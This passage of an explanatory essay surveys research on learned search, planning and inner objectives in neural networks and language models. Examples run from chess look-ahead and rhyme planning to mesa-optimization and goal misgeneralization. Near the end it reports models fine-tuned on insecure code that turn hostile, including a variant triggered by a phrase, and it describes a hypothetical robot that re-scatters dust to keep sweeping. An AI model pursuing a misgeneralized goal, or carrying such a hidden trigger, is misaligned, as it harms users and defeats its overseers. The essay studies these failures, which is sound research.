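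This is strong evidence that the network uses a future move to choose its first one. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. The puzzles also contained unusually many sacrifices, and the effects were weaker where the opponent replied on a different square from the first move.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe's accuracy for the seventh move was low, though better than on an untrained network. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two first moves. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as expected if it weighed the two lines against each other. However, Cruz can't rule out sophisticated pattern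 matching, because a network that recognized two familiar combinations and preferred the stronger match could behave the same way. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, split the network's computation into simpler parts and also report that it follows several lines of reasoning in parallel. Neither study recovers an algorithm in the detail available for Sokoban.

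Even a working look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's network has the right move at an intermediate layer but plays a different one. The look-ahead works much as it does in solved puzzles, and in 97 per cent of cases the network's forecast of the result is better after the right move. The late layers tend to replace sacrifices and checks with safer moves. When the researchers reduced the weight one late layer gave to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

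The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes, because Leela's network learns to match the results of a tree search, and that search would have put 93.1 per cent of its weight on the right move. A heuristic can therefore determine the final output of a network that contains look-ahead, so finding a search inside a network doesn't show that the network as a whole is a planner.

### Gradient descent inside transformers

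*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposes that a transformer learns from the examples in its input by carrying out gradient descent on them in its layers. If so, ordinary training has produced an optimizer whose inner objective is to reduce the prediction error on those examples. The earlier regression experiments showed how in-context learning depends on the number of training tasks, but not whether it works this way.

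The idea is easiest to follow for a model that predicts y as w · x. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared errors gives

w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the examples. The prediction for a new input x is then

w · x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

An attention layer compares the current input with each earlier one and adds up information from them, giving more weight to closer matches. In a simplified layer, the weight can be xᵢ · x and the information can be yᵢ, so a single layer can compute the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ · x) exactly. Suppose gradient descent fits y = wx to the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The first step gives w = 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1. The second raises w to 1.5 and the third to 1.75, so each step halves the distance to the correct value of 2.

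Even if a transformer can do this, training may not find the right weights. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies this question mathematically for linear regression and arrives at a version of gradient descent that adapts its steps to the data. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) cites a proof that a single simplified layer minimizes its training loss by implementing gradient descent, but argues that full transformers learn a faster, second-order method. If gradient descent halves the error at each step, it takes nine steps to bring an error of one half below a thousandth. A method that squares the error at each step takes four.

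The two methods eventually give the same answer, so researchers have to compare the intermediate layers to tell them apart. Like Chalmers's delta rule, the faster method is still an optimizer in the broad sense, but neither method compares plans or chooses actions.

The claim that transformers implement gradient descent internally is well supported for small networks trained on regression, but much less so for language models. "Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent" only hypothesized that its findings extend to language models, and "Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?" (2023) challenges that hypothesis. The networks in the regression experiments train only on regression problems, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text and may use the examples in its prompt mainly to recognize a familiar task. Also, a gradient step that sums over all the examples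 gives the same result in any order, but reordering them can change a language model's answer.

### Planned words in language models

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it chooses the rhyme first and writes towards it, rather than improvising and looking for a rhyme at the end. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarizes their experiment. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers broke its activations down into features, each of which stands for a recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

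When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the ending changed only if they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for a different word made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time. So the model had a target and used it. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. The two active candidates suggest that the model chooses between options, but the experiment doesn't show how.

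Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning if its representation of a future word meets two conditions: it must cause the model to produce that word, and it must shape the words leading up to that word. They tested the second condition with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models, the two smallest (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion models did somewhat better, and only the 14-billion model chose "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

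Editing the features inside the models confirmed that the models use the planned word. Removing the features for words like "accountant" made successful models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying the features by five made unsuccessful models much better. Editing hardly affected sentences that needed "a", presumably because the models choose "a" by default. In a similar task, smaller models computed the right number but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they didn't use the number early enough to choose the right verb.

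This kind of planning extends only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found that, when writing couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it.

Other studies find that planning, or the information it needs, increases with model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes at the line break detect more information about the coming rhyme in larger models. In the Gemma-3 family, its measure rises from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Probes show only that the information is present, so the models may not use it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning itself in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

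By contrast, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that Gemma-2-2B completes the same kind of rhyming task by improvising. The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of planning. *What's the plan?* counts a model as planning if it represents a family of rhymes in advance and chooses words that help it reach one. A model could do that without having selected a particular rhyming word.

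Jacopin's own experiments show how easily an editing test can mislead. He tested four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, using 444 combinations of poem and substitute rhyme. In all 247 combinations where the edit had a detectable effect, it worked best at the last position before the rhyming word. Random edits also tended to have their largest effect there, though it was much smaller. An edit there can push the next word directly towards the rhyme, so its success isn't evidence that the model had planned the rhyme.

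When Jacopin made the edit at the line break instead, the substitute word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. He also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that rhymed differently. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin doesn't think this refutes the Claude result, because his models are two to three orders of magnitude smaller and he had to find the features differently. But it shows that models can rhyme without a detectable plan at the line break, so a good rhyme is not evidence of planning.

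### Search in written reasoning

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason in text before they answer. These models often propose an approach, check it, find a mistake and return to an earlier step. This kind of search is much easier to study because the options are written out, so researchers can edit sentences instead of activations. For example, they can delete a check or reverse its result. If the model still gives the same answer, the check did not affect it.

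It is harder to say where the search came from. Before reinforcement learning begins, language models have already learned from text in which people write out proofs, corrections and failed attempts. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) describes the hypothesis that reinforcement learning leads a model to internalize search algorithms, and the rival hypothesis that it amplifies abilities the model already had.

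Most of the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning amplifies skills a model already has. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews studies in which models without this training also backtrack and check their work. According to one of those studies, reasoning models mainly learn when to use these skills. Models without the training also catch up if they get enough attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts has a 95 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise its success rate to 60 per cent, a large practical gain, without making it able to solve anything new. Comparing models over many attempts can be too generous to the one without the training, because some of its correct answers may be lucky guesses.

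A model's starting skills also affect how much reinforcement learning helps. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), models that had already learned to backtrack developed new solution strategies during reinforcement learning, while models without backtracking had limited or mixed gains.

*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) presents evidence for the other side. It describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples, and gives three examples of checking, self-correction and backtracking by the resulting model. However, Llama had already learned from a great deal of human writing. The examples show that these behaviours didn't have to be demonstrated during the final stage of training, but not that they began there.

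*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to think that reinforcement learning can teach efficient backtracking. It models reasoning as finding a path through a graph. A model trained only to imitate shortest paths gets no examples of leaving a dead end, so it need not learn how, and its search can take exponentially long. Reinforcement learning lets the model make its own wrong turns and rewards the attempts that recover from them. In this setting, the model provably learns to backtrack efficiently.

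Current language models probably learned most of their basic search moves from human writing, although it is not the only possible source of search. Reinforcement learning then trained them to use those moves more often and at better times. Their search is easier to see than the Sokoban network's, but they are weaker evidence that training creates search by itself.

Some models reason in activations instead of words, so their reasoning can't be read directly. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which answer such a model favoured at each step as it worked through multiple-choice questions. In 32 per cent of cases, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then settled on another. Accuracy was 34 per cent higher in these cases. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question,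 compared with 25 per cent by chance. The model seems to be rejecting a superficially attractive answer, but a heuristic that processes the question gradually could also switch answers without comparing the options.

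## From internal search to goals about the world

A program can search without pursuing goals of its own in the world. The Sokoban network, for example, searches for ways to push boxes onto targets, and its search covers only the squares of one puzzle. The argument about strong search worries people because an optimizer might pursue such goals.

A route-finder takes a map of a maze, compares paths and returns one. If somebody locks the exit afterwards, the route-finder does nothing, because its inner objective concerns only paths on the map. A delivery robot in the same maze would detect the locked exit and try another door. It steers events over time towards a result, but it might do so by fixed rules, without comparing routes.

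In Demski's terms from *Selection vs Control*, the route-finder is a selection process and the robot is a controller. We can judge a selection process by how well its answer scores on the map, but we have to judge a controller by where it ends up, because the best path on a wrong map can still lead into a wall.

### Tasks that reward steering

Suppose a task takes T steps, and each step has a chance e of meeting an obstacle that nobody could have foreseen. A program that fixes its plan at the start fails at the first obstacle. A program that watches what happens gets past a share r of them. Their chances of success are

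fixed plan: (1 − e)^T

steering: (1 − e(1 − r))^T.

If e is 1 per cent and r is 0.9, the results are as follows.

| Steps (T) | Fixed plan | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Steering adds little to the score on short tasks, so a base optimizer may not select programs with the extra code it requires. On long tasks, a fixed plan almost never works. Steering has no advantage if there are no obstacles (e = 0) or if the program gets no feedback from the world (r = 0).

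A program can steer without planning if it meets only a few kinds of obstacle, because one rule for each is enough. When most obstacles are new, the program has to work out a response from the result it is supposed to reach, so it needs some record of that result that stays the same while its actions change.

The score must also depend on what happens after the program acts. A program scored on matching stored answers can't raise its score by changing the world, however hard the questions are. An aim that lasts for a whole task can still end with it. A robot that receives a new address with each parcel has to keep going until it delivers that parcel, but if training scores every delivery separately, an aim that carries over to the next parcel brings no advantage.

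### Mesa-search and mesa-control

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski calls a learned optimizer a "mesa-searcher" and a learned system with any effective strategy for steering towards an objective a "mesa-controller". Mesa-controllers include mesa-searchers, but also systems that work like thermostats or have memorized effective interventions.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that this definition covers every highly competent policy. Demski then added the condition that a mesa-controller must not be "totally myopic". A very good question-answering system that considers only its current answer isn't steering the world, even if its answers are bad. By this standard, our route-finder is a searcher but not a controller. Demski admits that he isn't sure how to define "totally myopic", so the revised definition still leaves many cases undecided.

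He has two reasons for including controllers that don't search. The first is that if two systems are equally effective at bringing about the same bad outcome, it doesn't matter which of them searches. The second is that it is hard to say where search ends. Suppose a program has to enclose the largest possible rectangle with 100 metres of fence. It could try thousands of widths and keep the best. It could also use calculus. For a width of x metres, the area is x(50 − x) and its slope is 50 − 2x, which is zero when x is 25. The calculus method tries no alternatives, but it still uses an objective (area) and knowledge of the world (the length of the fence).

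Demski also raises the obvious objection to worrying about controllers, which is that it is unclear why a network would memorize effective strategies for an objective that nobody trained it on. A whole set of habits that all lead to the same wrong result is harder to explain than a single bad habit. Suppose a delivery robot has separate rules for lifts, stairs and locked doors. We can't infer from a mistake in the rule for lifts what the robot will do on the stairs. But if the robot works out all its moves from a stored destination, and the destination is wrong, then every move takes it towards the same wrong place. Demski therefore thinks that an explicitly represented objective may be the most useful mark of a dangerous system, whether or not the system searches.

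Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper on learned optimizers assumes, but doesn't establish, that a system that searches has enough structure for us to expect a coherent objective. In a footnote, they call this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. Guided missiles suggest that search isn't necessary, since a missile can pursue its target by following a formula. Search may not be sufficient either, because a program could use one small search to find routes and another to choose words, and the two objectives need not form a single aim.

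### The red-door maze

Even when a program has an inner objective, good behaviour in training doesn't determine what that objective is. In the earlier example of training mazes with only red doors, an agent that looks for red things scores as well as one that looks for doors. If the trained agent is then put in a maze with a blue door and some red objects that aren't doors, it might go to the door, go to a red object, or wander because it hasn't learned anything that works in the new maze. Only the second case combines competence with the wrong objective.

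More training on the same mazes doesn't make a door-seeking agent more likely than before. Suppose the base optimizer's built-in bias makes a red-seeking agent three times as likely as a door-seeking one. Both agents score perfectly on a million red-door mazes, so the odds after training are still three to one. If one maze in a thousand has a blue door and a red vase, the red-seeking agent's average score drops by up to 0.001, which gives training at least a slight difference to act on.

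A wrong objective can do more damage in an agent that acts over a long period. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. In training, this gets the floors clean. If the robot later finds a way to scatter the dust again, it will do so in order to sweep again. A robot whose only objective was to collect dust might vacuum the soil out of plant pots.

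Similar failures have occurred in real training. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarizes experiments in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. The agents learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. In another environment, agents trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents collected every key, although only half were useful.

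*Institutional AI* describes such results as the most direct evidence that goals emerge spontaneously. The results are good evidence that a competent system can do the wrong thing in new conditions, but weaker evidence that it has an inner objective, because an agent can move right by following a fixed rule or walk to the nearest key without planning what to do with it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines the ambiguity in the red-door maze as "goal-environment ambiguity". In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to predict whether code is correct, and the candidate goals differ only on adversarial code. The paper also notes a limit of Richens and Everitt's theorem that a robustly capable agent must have learned the causal structure of its environment. The theorem takes the agent's utility function as given, so an agent can understand its environment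 perfectly and still have a goal that matches the training objective only under training conditions.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a goal

A maze with a blue door can tell a red-seeking agent from a door-seeking one. Another ambiguity remains even if we know what a system would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied it for people, whose goals we try to infer from actions that are often irrational. They write a policy as

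π = p(R)

where R is a reward function, which scores actions in each state, and p is a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, mistakes and biases.

Their first theorem is that any policy is compatible with any reward function. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that ignores R and always returns π. We could explain an agent that always goes to red objects in at least three ways.

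| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best actions for its goal | Reach red objects |
| Chooses the worst actions for its goal | Avoid red objects |
| Ignores its goal and follows a fixed policy | None |

All three accounts predict the same behaviour in every maze, so no further observation can distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann show why a preference for short descriptions doesn't rule out the last two, though both look absurd. The second account only reverses two signs in the first, which takes a few extra bits. For the third, suppose the first account takes 2,050 bits. Those bits are enough to compute the policy, so "follow whatever policy these 2,050 bits produce, with no goal" is hardly any longer. The third account may even be much shorter than the first if there is a shorter way to describe the same behaviour. They argue that, for people, the account we would find reasonable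 is more complex than some of the absurd ones.

The same problem affects attempts to infer an objective from a trained system's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap has a trivial "behavioral objective", which gives 1 for doing what the bottle cap does and 0 for anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann construct one of their degenerate accounts the same way.

Even if all the accounts predict the same actions, it matters which one is right when the planner changes. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that has the objective of minimizing the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It behaves like a robot that wants clean rooms. If both learned that cleaning doesn't destroy dirt, the robot that wants clean rooms would keep cleaning, but this one would stop.

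Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals from behaviour requires assumptions that the behaviour can't supply, such as which mistakes people tend to make. Their result depends on the language used to measure length, and parts of it are only semi-formal. It also covers only behaviour, whereas researchers can apply the tests for planning to a neural network's internal activations. This may show whether the network computes its actions from a stored goal.

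### Inherited goals in a simulated world

*Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes an early simulation that put goals and behaviour in separate neural networks and let evolution shape both. The simulated creatures lived in a world with plants to eat, predators to avoid and trees to shelter in. Each creature inherited an evaluation network, which rated how good its situation was from what it sensed and stayed fixed for life. It also had an action network, which chose its moves, but it inherited only that network's starting weights.

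Learning then adjusted the action network to favour moves that improved the creature's rating. For example, if a creature's rating rose from 0.3 to 0.7 when it stepped towards a plant, it became more likely to step towards plants. Nobody had specified that plants were good, but creatures with useful ratings tended to survive and reproduce, and their offspring inherited the evaluation network with occasional mutations.

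Populations with both evolution and learning survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one of them. Ackley and Littman also ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit, until it died out. Early in that run, selection mainly preserved the genes for rating plants, which suggests that the creatures had to learn to approach food. Later, it mainly preserved the genes for the starting behaviour towards plants. By then the creatures approached food from birth, so how their evaluation networks rated it mattered less.

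The simulation shows that selection on survival alone can produce inherited goals that guide learning. Like human goals, these goals were stand-ins for reproductive fitness, since the creatures rated what they could sense rather than how many descendants they had. But Ackley and Littman built in the division between evaluation and action, so the result doesn't show that a search would create a separate goal on its own. The simulation's later history also suggests that a goal can lose its influence once creatures inherit the behaviour they used to learn from it.

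A later paper, *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), also avoids a fixed objective. It defines success as survival, because a permanent objective chosen by the modeller may not suit new conditions. It calls for agents that determine their own goals and turn them into rewards for learning, so the design again includes a place for goals.

### How trained goals generalize

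If an agent trained on one set of goals has consistent preferences in new situations, it has more than a collection of unrelated habits. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested for such consistency in agents that learned to find objects in small mazes. Each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. They trained 12 agents on a single goal, such as a red cross, and 96 more on two goals in succession, with three million steps for each goal.

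They then put the agents into new mazes that each contained two objects, including some with a colour and shapes that no agent had seen in training. Each agent faced each of the 276 possible pairs 100 times. These agents had trained only in mazes with one object, so training had never rewarded them for preferring one object to another.

To test whether the preferences were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

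P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If an agent chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often, the formula predicts that it will choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object each agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

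Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and the new feature of the second goal less.

Brown and Young reproduced these patterns with a model that tracks a few hidden values through training. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose training on an object raises the values of its colour and shape equally until they add up to 2. If the first goal is a red cross, red and crosses each reach a value of 1. If the second goal is a red ring, red already has a value of 1, so training adds 0.5 each to red and rings. Crosses are still worth 1 and rings only 0.5, so given a green cross and a green ring, the agent would go to the cross, although its most recent rewards came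 from rings. If the two stages were reversed, it would go to the ring.

These results show that an agent's goal is hard to predict from its latest training objective alone, because the order of training matters too. They also show that the outcome can follow regular rules. But coherent choices don't require a search or a stored goal, since a network strongly drawn to crosses and weakly drawn to rings could produce the same scores. Each maze also ended when the agent reached an object, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would protect its goal or pursue it from one task to the next.

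### Persistent aims or context-bound skills

People disagree about what training on long tasks does to current language models. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that learning to succeed at hard tasks also teaches a system to act as if it wanted things, because succeeding involves persisting and finding ways around obstacles. The table of fixed plans and steering supports part of this, since a model that gives up at the first obstacle will rarely finish a thousand-step task. A commenter on *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* suggests that systems of intermediate ability may be a mess of heuristics, but that a system must represent a complex goal internally to pursue it very well.

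On the opposite view, training produces skills that depend on their context. A model may work on a program for hours, getting around one error after another, yet make no attempt to continue that work in its next conversation, because its aim came from the user's request and ended with the task. Training across many requests may favour this, since a model that kept pursuing its last goal would do badly on the next request. Demski's point about separate habits also supports this view. If no common objective lies behind the habits, a bad habit in one setting gives little reason to expect a related one elsewhere.

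The first view doesn't by itself explain how persistence within a task becomes an aim that outlasts the task. One possibility is that a model learns a goal useful in nearly every task, such as getting a high score, and pursues it whatever the user asks for. The second view has to explain why the effects of training sometimes spread far beyond the training tasks.

Brown and Young mention several recent studies in which language models behaved in unexpected and often worrying ways after further training. In one 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. In another version, the models learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present,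 and their harmful answers to other questions also appeared mainly with the trigger.

The models' behaviour therefore spread to new subjects but still depended heavily on context. The training consisted of short coding answers, so the results don't show how training for success on long tasks would affect models. To test this, researchers could train models on long tasks with a different goal each time and check whether the models pursue any common aim when the user has asked for something else.
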